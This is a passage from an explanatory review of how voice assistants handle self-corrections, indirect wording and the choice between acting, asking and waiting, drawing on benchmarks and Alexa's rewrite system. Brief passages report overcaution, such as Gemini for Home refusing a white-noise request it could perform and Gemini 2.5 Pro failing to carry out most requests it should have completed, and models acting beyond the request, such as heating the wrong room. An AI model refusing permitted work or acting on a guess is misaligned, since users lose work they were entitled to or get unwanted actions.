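| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 41% | 33% | 25% | 35% | 23.2% |

Success on self-corrections ranged from 0.588 for GPT-Realtime to 0.176 for the cascade. Lin and colleagues describe 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every self-correction score is a multiple of 1/17, so GPT-Realtime apparently passed 10 of 17 recordings and the cascade passed 3. With so few recordings, each one changes a score by about six percentage points. GPT-Realtime's lead over Gemini Live 2.5 is only two recordings, but its seven-recording lead over the cascade is harder to attribute to chance.

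In Liu and colleagues' test, a cascade with the same two main components, Whisper and GPT-4o, kept 99% of its accuracy on corrections. The tasks differ in several ways, so the scores are not directly comparable, but timing probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave the cascade a finished recording. In the live test, according to Lin and colleagues, Whisper could finalise its transcript before the user's correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the new value.

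In one recording, a user asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight-search tool 2.27 seconds before she finished speaking, with Rome as the destination, and never corrected it. The cascade also used Rome, even though it called the tool 1.79 seconds after she finished. Delaying the tool call doesn't help if an earlier part of the system has already stopped processing the user's speech. GPT-Realtime made its first call 2.55 seconds after she finished, with the correct city and date. Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox also used the correct arguments, but their spoken replies did not answer the request properly.

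The same speed helps when the user doesn't change their mind. One user fluently asked for a currency conversion, a change of payment account and a check of card benefits. Gemini Live 3.1 did all three correctly and answered in 3.9 seconds, while GPT-Realtime took 9.2. Across all the recordings, the average time to a useful answer was 4.3 seconds for Gemini Live 3.1, 6.9 for GPT-Realtime and 10.1 for the cascade.

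Among the five direct systems, GPT-Realtime made the fewest early tool calls and handled the most self-corrections, while Grok made the most early calls and handled the fewest. The other three don't follow a clear order. Some early calls are less harmful than the scores suggest, because *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fails any session that includes a call the user's correction has made obsolete. An assistant that searched for flights to Rome, heard "Milan", searched again and booked the right flight would fail, even though the user lost nothing.

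Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 recordings, but in 86% of those cases it had called a tool. A user who hears nothing will probably repeat the request, and the assistant might then carry it out twice.

### Newer voice models

Later tests on the same recordings show some progress overall but do not report self-corrections separately. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, found that GPT-Realtime passed 61% of the requests and Gemini-3.5 Flash passed 65%. They ran Gemini-3.5 Flash as a turn-based model, which answers only after the user's turn is complete, so its failures cannot be due to early tool calls. A system with perfect timing would still have to get names, dates and multi-step requests right.

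OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, passed 48.45% of the conversations in a broader test called Audio MultiChallenge, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed 34.73%. The test covers four abilities, including handling spoken corrections, remembering earlier instructions and staying consistent, so the gain may have little to do with corrections.

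GPT-Live-1, released in July 2026, listens while it speaks. This ability, called *full-duplex* after the telephone engineering term, lets the model hear a correction that begins during its reply, but does not guarantee that the model will wait for one.

### Deciding that the speaker has finished

The simplest way to detect the end of a request is to wait for a fixed length of silence. If the limit is half a second, a user who pauses for a second to remember a street name will be cut off. If the limit is two seconds, every reply comes at least two seconds late. Uberti and Malkani's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* describes the same conflict between cutting users off and replying too slowly in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, which used a small model called a turn detector to decide when the user had finished.

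Newer detectors also analyze the words, an approach that Xu and colleagues trace through several recent systems. "Book a flight to" is unfinished, so the detector can allow a longer pause. This works well for hesitations in the middle of a phrase but helps much less with self-corrections. "Book a flight to New York" is a complete request, and the speaker's words don't show that she is about to change it until she says "no".

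*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current systems speak when a user pauses for 1.5 seconds mid-sentence. A simulated cascade that treated half a second of silence as the end of the user's turn spoke during every pause. Gemini Live 3.1 spoke during 54% of pauses, GPT-Live-1 during 23% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 during 13%.

These figures understate how often GPT-Live-1 starts speaking while the user is pausing. He and colleagues timed each system from the user's end of the connection, where GPT-Live-1's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. When they used the server's clock to remove that delay, they found that GPT-Live-1 had started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses, but the user was usually talking again by the time its speech reached her.

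GPT-Realtime-2.1 may have benefited from a similar delay. He and colleagues had set it to end the user's turn after half a second of silence, but its replies typically began about 1.5 seconds after the user stopped. A delayed reply can therefore hide a system's early decision that the user has finished. This matters more for actions than for conversation, because the system might send a tool call as soon as it makes that decision, even if the reply comes later. The test did not include tool calls, and GPT-Live-1 leaves those to a separate model, so the test does not show that GPT-Live-1 would act early as well as speak early.

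People reply even faster, typically starting about 0.15 seconds before the other speaker's turn ends, according to a finding that He and colleagues cite. A person who starts to answer too soon can stop. An assistant can also stop a spoken reply, but it can't stop an action it has already completed, such as booking a flight.

### Speaking early and acting late

An assistant can therefore reply quickly but wait before acting on a command. Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the *commitment boundary*, the point at which the system lets a plan, a stored record or an action depend on its interpretation. Before that point, the system can revise its interpretation freely. It might search for flights to New York while the user is speaking, but wait to book one until she has had a chance to correct herself. How long it should wait depends on how much harm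 a wrong action would do.

If the user corrects herself, the assistant must also discard anything it based on the old words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a shopper asks for two laptops and then changes the order to one tablet. The assistant needs a product number from an earlier search to add an item to the basket. If it searched for laptops and then changed only the quantity, it would add one laptop.

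Hu and colleagues built a system that uses one model to speak and another to call tools. When a request needs a tool, the speaking model says something like "Let me pull that up" before it sends the transcript to the second model. The phrase takes about a second, which gives the recogniser time to finish the transcript. On the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings, the system talked over the user about half the time, often with a remark such as "Okay, I am here" during a pause. But it kept listening, so the second model usually received the complete request. The interruptions might still annoy users or discourage a hesitant speaker from finishing a sentence.

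Training can also improve a model's timing. Chen and colleagues trained a full-duplex model called Duopra with a reward that penalized replying too early or too late. The model lost 0.3 points for taking over during a pause of at least 0.7 seconds, and a full point for staying silent for more than six seconds after the user had finished. It also lost 0.6 points for every value it used that the user had already corrected.

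On a separate test of turn-taking, Duopra took over during 5.4% of pauses, compared with 18.1% for the model it was built from. It also responded more often when the user had finished, 75.6% of the time instead of 59.1%. A better model can therefore reduce both interruptions and missed turns, whereas changing a silence limit reduces one but increases the other.

Duopra still passed only 47.7% of its sessions on the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings when it called the tools itself. Its most common failure, in 58 of 300 sessions, was calling the right tools with a wrong value. Not all of these failures came from speakers correcting themselves. In one case, the model heard the letter O in an order number as a zero.

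## Different wordings of the same request

Even a fluent request that the recogniser transcribes correctly can fail because of its wording. The user may *paraphrase* a command, saying "kill the lamp" for "turn off the lamp". She may make an *indirect request*, which describes a problem or a wish instead of an action, as in "it's freezing in here". She may leave out a detail that seems obvious to her, such as which of twelve lights she wants on. Or she may use an unofficial name, such as "the big light" for a lamp that her app lists as "Ceiling 2".

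None of these wordings is an error by the user. Someone who says "kill the lamp" has chosen her words, and anybody else in the room would understand them, whereas saying "Tuesday" for "Thursday" is a slip. Practice doesn't remove the variation. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah watched people use Apple's Voice Control and found that they kept slipping back into synonyms after they had mastered the correct commands.

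### One request in five wordings

Suppose a home has two thermostats, which the app lists as "living room thermostat" and "bedroom thermostat". A user in the living room wants the room warmer. The table shows what a fixed-phrase system, an intent classifier and a language model would typically do with five ways of asking.

| Wording | Fixed phrases | Intent classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
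| "Set the living room thermostat to 21" | Works | Works | Works |
| "Make it 21 in the living room" | Nothing happens | Works if its training examples included similar sentences | Works |
| "Set the lounge heating to 21" | Nothing happens | Picks the right intent but finds no device with that name | Probably works out which thermostat she means |
| "Set the thermostat to 21" | Nothing happens | Picks the right intent, then follows a programmed rule for the missing room | Asks which one, or picks one |
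| "It's freezing in here" | Nothing happens | May find no suitable intent, or pick a wrong one such as a weather report | Probably turns up the heating, but has to choose the room and the temperature |

In a fixed-phrase system, a developer has to add "lounge" and every other synonym by hand. A language model can instead use general knowledge, for example that a lounge is a living room and that people who are cold want heat. However, it has to infer more when the user gives less detail.

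*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much indirect wording reduces models' success by giving them typed requests in a simulated home. One indirect request, "It feels too sticky here in the living room", should lead the model to turn on a dehumidifier. GPT-4.1 carried out 84% of explicit commands but only 44% of indirect requests, while GPT-5.1 carried out 86% and 80%.

GPT-4.1 understood the indirect requests better than its score suggests. It sometimes set a light to change gradually over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the result too early. With a three-second delay before the check, GPT-4.1's score rose to 62%. Seo and colleagues sorted its failures on indirect requests and found that 71% were mistakes in operating the devices, such as choosing the wrong one or skipping a required step, and only 11% were misreadings of what the user wanted. GPT-5.1 did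 much better but took an average of 109 seconds per indirect request.

Some requests make sense only to a listener who can see or hear the room. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, gave models a view of the room, its sounds and a spoken request. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right device 95.3% of the time when the user named it, and 97.6% when the user mentioned its noise, as in "silence that humming noise". The rate fell to 76.4% when the user pointed and said "turn that off", and to 72.4% for phrases like "the AC in my room". People scored above 91% on all four kinds of request. To interpret "my room", a model has to recognise the speaker and look up which room is theirs. Some of the other models often skipped this step and chose a device in the room where the speaker was, or chose none.

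A voice assistant can understand an indirect request and still not know which device to use. In an example from *SMH-Bench* (2026), a user says "The living room is a little hot" when the room has both a fan and an air conditioner. The reference answer is to ask which one to adjust.

### Translating speech into accepted commands

Voice Control accepts "delete", "insert" and "correct", but the people in Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah's study also said "remove", "add" and "fix", which it rejected. In response, the researchers built VoiceAlign, a program that lets people use such variations without any change to Voice Control.

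VoiceAlign captures the user's speech first and allows pauses of up to three seconds. It then gives a language model the transcript, the selected text and the last five commands. The model rewrites the request in a form Voice Control accepts, so "select the word apple" becomes "select apple". A synthetic voice speaks the rewritten command into a virtual microphone, and Voice Control responds as if the user had said it.

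The instructions to the language model limit how much it can guess. The model may fill in an argument only with consecutive words the user spoke, apart from a few defined cases such as "that" for text already selected. It must also rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and rewrite the command only when the rating is high. If the user says "insert the word apple" without saying where, VoiceAlign suggests ways to complete the command instead of choosing a place.

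Sixteen people corrected 20 sentences each with Voice Control alone, and 12 other people did the same with VoiceAlign added. With VoiceAlign, 13.7% of commands failed, compared with 26.9% without it, and each correction took an average of 3.7 commands instead of 4.9. Multiplying these failure rates by the reported share of each cause gives a rough estimate of how often each cause made a command fail.

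| Cause of failure | Voice Control alone | With VoiceAlign |
|---|---|---|
| The user paused for too long | 8.9% of commands | 0% |
| Voice Control did not accept the wording | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| A recogniser misheard the command | 8.4% | 10.5% |

More flexible wording therefore removed about seven failures per 100 commands, and the longer pauses about nine. Mishearing did not improve and may have become slightly worse. With VoiceAlign, software has to recognise each command twice, and Voice Control sometimes had trouble with the synthetic voice.

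The two groups may also have differed in skill, and the VoiceAlign group could see a live transcript, which probably helped them. All the participants were fluent English speakers aged 24 to 35, so the results may not apply to people who find speech recognition harder to use.

Half the participants noticed a delay, because the language model could take two or three seconds to respond. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah later trained a much smaller model that ran on a laptop and responded within 0.2 seconds. It produced exactly the expected output for 90.6% of 150 artificial test commands, but they did not try it with users.

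### Learning from users' own rephrasings

For Alexa, Amazon instead took rewrites from users' own second attempts. When a request fails, people often rephrase it, and the new wording shows what they meant the first time. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from these attempts automatically.

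They collected three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers and grouped requests that followed each other within 45 seconds. A group ended in failure if the user interrupted with something like "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not do what they asked. Otherwise, the system counted it as a success. It then scored each possible rewrite of a request:

score = R × P(success | rewrite)

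R measures how often people who start with the original request go on to the rewrite, whether directly or after trying other wordings. P(success | rewrite) is how often the rewritten request ends the group successfully. Suppose 60% of people whose request comes through as "play maj and dragons" go on to "play imagine dragons", and 90% of requests for "imagine dragons" end the group successfully. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If only 10% of people are satisfied after the original request, the system rewrites it for everyone.

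The same method corrected both mishearings and unexpected wordings, because it relied only on which requests succeeded. It learned to turn "don't ever play that song again" into "thumbs down this song", and "turn the volume to half" into "volume five". Alexa made these changes without asking, because asking each time would also have annoyed users. In a live comparison of more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. In later measurements, 11.8 rewrites clearly helped for every one that clearly hurt.

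Some of the harmful rewrites came from users who had given up on their original request. The system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", a different album. The researchers suggest that the original request had often failed for a time, so users had asked for something similar instead, and the system treated the second request as a better wording of the first. It also learned to replace "play swaggy playlist" with "shuffle my songs", probably because users had tried several things and settled for anything that worked.

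A rewrite can also help most users but fail a few. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Alexa often misheard "play team", a request for a song by Lorde, as "play theme". The system learned to change "play theme" to "play team by lorde". If 95 of every 100 people whose request is transcribed as "play theme" want Lorde's song, this rewrite helps those 95 and fails the other five, even if Alexa heard them correctly. This is the same problem as with Anna and Hannah, except that the majority now consists of other customers, so even someone who has never listened to Lorde can get her song by mistake.

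Rewriting also distorts the evidence about whether a rewrite is needed. Once Alexa changed "play theme" automatically, the original words seemed to succeed, so the system could drop the rewrite until the failures returned. Counting the rewrite as something the user had said could make a wrong rewrite seem justified. When Alexa wrongly changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", the resulting failures made "la da dee" look like a bad request.

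The 2022 system kept users' words separate from its own rewrites and compared how well requests worked with and without each rewrite. In tests in six languages, it produced 23% to 31% fewer failed requests than the older system. But it still needed a lot of evidence for each rewrite, so rare and personal requests tended to be handled the way most users' requests were. A popular rewrite that suddenly stopped working could also stay in use for a long time, because it took a similar number of failures to outweigh its past successes. Amazon relied on other systems to handle personal requests and to block bad rewrites sooner.

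### When a flexible assistant should not have acted

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise requests they should question or refuse. It used 10,000 artificial conversations about smart homes, in synthetic speech with hesitations and background noise. Some requests were ambiguous, for example because the home had two bedrooms and the user didn't say which one. The models had a full list of the home's devices and an instruction never to guess.

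Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, missed 93.3% of the ambiguous requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 10.6%, so the weakness is not inherent to language models. But Pro also failed to give the expected response to 73% of the requests that it should have carried out and confirmed. Its low miss rate may therefore be partly due to a general tendency not to act.

All three Gemini models in the test did badly when a user referred to a device or routine (a saved set of actions) that did not exist, giving the wrong response in over 70% of these cases. Chen and colleagues report that the models often tried to force an action instead of telling the user that it was missing.

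The same three models did better in the simulated home that Seo and colleagues built. When an explicit command was impossible to carry out, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the problem and explained it 72% of the time. Those requests were typed, and the models could use a tool to check a room's devices before acting, which may explain some of the difference. Impossible requests were harder to handle when they were worded indirectly. GPT-5.1 responded correctly to 92% of the explicit ones but only 50% of the indirect ones. In one case, a user wanted the kitchen warmer, but it had no heat pump, and GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room instead.

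### Reported faults in Gemini for Home

During 2026, Google was moving its smart speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home, which uses a language model. Users reported many wrong actions, but they can seldom tell whether the assistant misinterpreted a request or an ordinary software fault occurred.

Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes the case that looks most like bad interpretation. In January, a user asked for white noise, and Gemini refused and said it could only broadcast messages. It played the sound after the user insisted, so the speaker was able to carry out the request, and the fault was probably in how the model decided what to do.

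The broadcast failures in July are harder to classify. Broadcasting plays a message on the other speakers in the house, but a user who said "Time for dinner" got the reply "I don't eat", according to Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026). Gemini appeared to treat the announcement as conversation. However, the feature had stopped working only days earlier, and Google said it was working on a fix, which suggests that a software change had broken something. If the change had cut Gemini off from the broadcast tool, for instance, it might have replied conversationally because it could not send the message. The older Google Assistant, which was not a language model, also failed to process some one-sentence broadcasts, according to 9to5Google, so users had to say "broadcast", wait for a question and then give the message.

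In November, users complained that Gemini was playing the wrong music. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests*, reports that a request for "Yellow Submarine" by the Beatles produced an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". A request for Lana Del Rey produced another artist's song with her name in the title. The assistant seemed to be using only some of the words in each request.

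Mishearing cannot easily explain all of these cases. One user had linked alarms to particular songs in advance, and the alarms played the wrong music too. "Planet Caravan" by Black Sabbath became an album called "Black Sabbath" by Ryan Adams. The fault probably lay after speech recognition, either in how the model turned the request into a search or in how the music service matched it. Most of the complaints appeared within one day, which again suggests a software change, although one user had described a similar problem almost a month earlier. Google had not given a cause when Steele wrote. *Google says it fixed the playlist bug driving Home users crazy* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google also gave no cause when it announced a fix for an August fault in which speakers played the wrong playlists.

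These reports don't show how often Gemini for Home fails, and Google kept changing the assistant. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* that a September update let it understand a much wider range of wordings and handle a music command and another command in one request. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that some users were warming to the assistant by late November, particularly because it had become faster.

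### Strict or flexible phrasing

The main advantage of strict phrasing is that the same words always do the same thing. Users can also learn from failure, at least when the system shows them what went wrong. People using Voice Control usually needed three attempts per command at first and two after some practice. They might have learned faster if they had known whether the software had rejected their wording, misheard them or stopped listening.

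When an assistant accepts only fixed wordings, people must memorise commands and recall them while speaking. "It is not natural; it is not the way we speak," one participant told Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah. Flexible phrasing removes most of this work, which matters especially to people with impaired memory and to children, who may not know the official names of things.

A flexible assistant can still depend on exact wording without giving users a list of phrases that work. 9to5Google reports that with Gemini for Home, "play my news brief" plays broadcasts from the user's chosen news sources, while the phrase people used before gets advice about settings. A phrase that works can also stop working. Amazon updated Alexa's rewrites every day, so a phrase that found the right song one day could find a different one the next.

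For most home assistants, a better compromise is to let users speak freely but strictly limit which actions the software will accept. VoiceAlign, for example, accepts "fix" for "correct", but converts everything into a small set of commands and shows the user the result, so she can see what the assistant is about to do and can learn the standard wording. A smart-home system could similarly reject any tool call for a device that is not in the home. That check would not have stopped GPT-4.1 from heating the living room instead of the kitchen, because the living room did have a heat pump. To catch that mistake, the software would also have to compare the room in the tool call with the room the user named.

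## How sure an assistant must be before it acts

A smart-home system can reject a command for a device that does not exist, but a similar check doesn't help when the user may have meant either Anna or Hannah, because both are in her contacts. In the earlier example, the chance that she meant Anna was 0.75. The assistant can call Anna at once or ask "Anna or Hannah?", but the question will be unnecessary three times in four.

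### Acting or asking

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a rule for this choice. They adapt Chow's reject rule, under which a classifier gives no answer when its confidence falls below a level that depends on the costs. An assistant can ask a question instead of giving up. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is the one the user wants, G the gain from a right action, C the cost of a wrong one, and κ (kappa) the cost to the user of answering a question. On average:

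value of acting = p × G − (1 − p) × C

value of asking = G − κ

The second line assumes that the answer always leads to the right action. Acting is then at least as good as asking when (1 − p) × (G + C) ≤ κ. The left side is the average loss from acting without asking, since a mistake costs the user C and also deprives her of G. Rearranging gives the threshold for acting:

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

Latif and colleagues set G at 1 and κ at 0.3. If the penalty for a wrong action is 1, the assistant needs a probability of at least 0.85 before it acts. If a wrong action is hard to undo and the penalty is 10, it needs 0.97. The same evidence can therefore be enough to read out the weather but too weak to place an order.

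Suppose that each call to the wrong person subtracts 1 from the total value. The 0.75 chance that the user meant Anna is below the 0.85 needed to call without asking, so the assistant should ask. Over the 240 unclear requests in the earlier example, calling Anna every time gives 180 right calls and 60 wrong ones, worth 180 − 60 = 120. Asking every time is worth 240 × 0.7 = 168 and also lets the user reach Hannah. Calling Anna without asking would be better only if a wrong call subtracted less than 0.2.

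Questions can fail, because users mishear them, answer vaguely or walk away. Let q be the probability that a question settles the matter, and M the cost of doing nothing about a genuine request. The value of asking falls to q × G − (1 − q) × M − κ, and the threshold becomes:

p ≥ 1 − ((1 − q) × (G + M) + κ) / (G + C)

The table uses M = 0.5, the value in Latif and colleagues' experiments.

| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold if questions always work | Threshold if they work 80% of the time |
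|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

If questions work only 80% of the time, the assistant should call Anna after all, because its confidence of 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.70. The threshold hardly changes for actions where a mistake would be serious.

This version assumes that the assistant does nothing after a failed question. But an assistant that often mishears a user may also mishear her answer and act on the mistake. Asking is then better than acting only if q exceeds p by more than κ / (G + C). Suppose the assistant is 75% sure of the address for a parcel, would understand the answer 80% of the time, and C is 10 for a wrong delivery. Asking is slightly better than sending the parcel at once, but both are worse than doing nothing. It would be better to let the user type the address.

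### Why a clear transcript is not enough

A recogniser's confidence covers only part of p. Latif and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for an action to be right: the user must have been speaking to the assistant (which researchers call *addressedness*), she must be allowed to give the command, and the assistant must have recovered the content correctly.

The probability that all three hold cannot be higher than the smallest of their separate probabilities. If the assistant is 99% sure of the words but only 40% sure that the user was talking to it, p is at most 0.4. A better recogniser would not raise that limit. In tests on recorded side talk, adding evidence about who was being addressed prevented most of the actions the assistant should not have taken.

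Three fairly high probabilities can still give a low p. If each is 0.95 and they are independent, p is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. With the costs above, that is high enough only for actions with a cost of about 1.1 or less. Even if the three are not independent, p lies between 0.85 and 0.95, so it cannot reach the 0.97 needed for an action with a cost of 10. To reach 0.97, three independent probabilities would each have to be about 0.99.

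Latif and colleagues apply this to the Oak Street parcel, using illustrative numbers. They assume a 0.9 chance that the user was addressing the assistant, a 0.85 chance that the voice is the account holder's, and a confidence of 0.55 in the house number. The product is about 0.42, so the assistant asks "fifteen or fifty?" and places the order once the user says "fifteen".

If that answer settled the number but left the other two probabilities the same, p would rise only to about 0.77 by the formula, still well short of 0.97. The answer is also good evidence that the person is talking to the assistant, and it provides more speech for checking the voice. But a guest could also answer "fifteen", so the assistant might need to confirm who is speaking before it sends anything expensive.

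Loosely worded requests add another source of doubt, even when the assistant hears them perfectly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that a single confidence score doesn't show why the assistant is unsure. A shopping assistant may be unsure because many products look alike, and it should then compare them more carefully. If it is unsure because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size or colour, it should ask for those details.

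Matsnev had language models give two scores at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for their uncertainty about whether the request was complete. When the uncertainty score passed a fixed limit, the software made the model ask for clarification. In a simulated home where half the tasks lacked important details, this raised the average F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a method with a single confidence score. However, the limit is the same for every request, so the method treats an incomplete request for a song like an incomplete request for a bank transfer.

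### When to keep listening

While the user is still speaking, the assistant has a third option, which is to wait. Waiting annoys her a little, but she may be about to say "no, Boston". Latif and colleagues propose that the assistant should stop waiting when:

expected value after listening longer − value of the best decision now ≤ cost of the delay

Suppose a user has just said "book a flight to New York", and there is a 2% chance that she will correct herself in the next 0.4 seconds. The assistant is otherwise certain what she wants. If a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one −10, booking now has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. After 0.4 seconds the assistant will know whether she has changed her mind, so it can expect a value of 1, less any penalty for the delay. If that penalty is 0.05, waiting is worth 0.95, so the assistant should wait even though its confidence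 of 0.98 is above the 0.97 threshold for acting instead of asking.

If she had asked only to *search* for flights, the penalty for a mistake might be 1. Searching immediately would then be worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Waiting would gain 0.04, which is less than the penalty for the delay, so the assistant should start the search.

Latif and colleagues tested a simpler version in a simulation of 200,000 two-second requests. The simulated speaker corrected herself in 15% of them and hesitated without changing anything in another 10%. Under one rule, the assistant acted as soon as it could. Under another, it always waited until the request seemed complete. Under a third, it waited only before risky actions, which made up 40% of the total.

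| Rule | Risky requests with a correction where the assistant acted on the old words | Average time before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 38.6% | 0.92 s |
| Always wait | 2.4% | 2.00 s |
| Wait only before risky actions | 2.4% | 1.36 s |

Waiting only before risky actions prevented as many of these errors as always waiting, and added just 0.44 seconds on average. Risky requests took about a second longer, while low-risk ones went through as quickly as before.

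The result comes only from simulation. The simulation gave the rules a noisy but useful score for how complete each request was, whereas real assistants have trouble telling when someone has finished. All the simulated corrections also came within the two seconds, so the test does not show how long an assistant should wait after a request that seems finished.

### Earlier systems that tracked their doubts

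Early voice interfaces, such as telephone systems, used the recogniser's confidence score to decide whether to accept a request, ask the user to confirm it or reject it. A typical system might accept anything above one threshold, reject anything below a lower one and ask about anything in between. The same two thresholds often applied to every action, so the system could ask for confirmation too often on harmless requests and too rarely on risky ones.

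In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research linked such thresholds to the value of the outcome. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. The comparison gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting. Latif and colleagues' values also give a minimum for asking, which is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is addressing the assistant exceeds κ / (G + M), or 0.2 with their numbers. They add that designers should set this minimum higher because questioning a bystander has social drawbacks.

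Later *dialogue managers*, the programs that decided what a voice system should do next, kept a probability for each goal the user might have and updated it after every turn. Engineers modelled the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It is "partially observable" because the system has only noisy evidence of the user's goal. The system chose its next move, such as a confirmation question, based on the expected reward over the rest of the conversation.

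This would help the user who cannot get through to Hannah. After her first unclear request, the probabilities are 0.75 for Anna and 0.25 for Hannah. If she repeats it and the sound again fits "Hannah" three times better, a system that keeps the first result will put both at 0.5. A third such attempt will raise Hannah to 0.75. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent evidence. If her accent makes "Anna" sound that way every time, repeating the request should change the probabilities much less.

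According to Latif and colleagues, assistants built on language models have mostly dropped this machinery. The model takes a written or spoken request and produces a tool call directly. The system doesn't list other things the user might have meant or estimate how serious a mistake would be, and it asks or waits only if the model happens to produce a question or silence instead of a call. Latif and colleagues compared nine research systems that act on audio and found that none had an explicit step for deciding whether to act. They acknowledge that commercial assistants do confirm some risky actions.

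The change had a practical reason. A dialogue manager for train tickets could list every station, but a general assistant cannot list everything a person might want. Planning over all possible conversations is too slow even for much smaller problems.

### Letting the user correct a mistake

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) brings back part of the older approach without a fixed list of goals. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its action, which is the *value of information*. REVOIR asks the question only if that value outweighs the effort of reading and answering it, and otherwise acts immediately.

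An assistant does not need to keep asking questions until it is certain, because some uncertainty, such as whether the user said "call" or "phone", does not change the action.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked.

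In a second test, on ambiguous written questions, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, and the combined total fell, while it rose for the other methods compared. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think did not produce the same judgement. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

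Being able to correct the assistant also changes the decision about Anna. Suppose the assistant announces "calling Anna", and the user can always say "no, Hannah" and reach the right person. The only harm from a mistake is then the trouble of correcting it. With a 25% chance of a mistake, the assistant should act if a correction is less than four times as much trouble as answering a question. This probably holds if the user can stop the call before Anna's phone rings, but not if the call wakes Anna.

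The argument depends on the user noticing the mistake. The simulated users knew what they wanted and checked every answer. By the time a real user notices that a parcel has gone astray, the mistake is no longer easy to correct.

### When people ask

People also weigh uncertainty against the downsides of each response, though less precisely than the formula does. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people short written scenes in which, for example, a customer asks a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them alcoholic. The scene also indicated whether customers almost always preferred one kind or might prefer either. Participants chose whether to list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

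Uncertainty made people more likely to ask a question only when the list of drinks was long. When the list was short, it made them more likely to name every drink instead. Naming them all was always safe, so people asked when doing that took too much effort.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used requests that were closer to voice commands. In one scene, a friend said "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenes, a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to take each action on a scale from 0 to 100.

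Adding a second possible choice raised the rating for asking by an estimated 20 points, but adding a third raised it no further. People's willingness to act fell by about 26 points with the second choice and another 8 with the third. When a mistake would be more serious, the rating for asking rose by only 4 or 5 points.

A threshold would produce roughly this pattern. The chance of picking the right door is 0.5 with two equally likely doors and 0.33 with three. Both are far below 0.85, so a person following the rule would ask in either case. The small effect of cost is harder to judge, because the experiment did not include cases where the chance of being right was around 0.9 and cost should determine whether a person asks.

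To explain the first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues used *expected regret*, the average difference between the results of acting now and acting with full information. In Latif and colleagues' terms, this is (1 − p) × (G + C), the same loss that their rule compares with the cost of a question. The main difference is that people shift gradually from acting to asking, so in the fitted model the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret. This model predicted the answers better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost, although it missed some habits, such as a tendency to name whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

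### How well language models hold back

A language model might learn to make this judgement without a formula. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of typed tasks in simulated software. Each pair had one task that the model should carry out and an almost identical one that it should refuse or ask about. The one change between them might remove a necessary detail, make the request ambiguous or introduce a contradiction.

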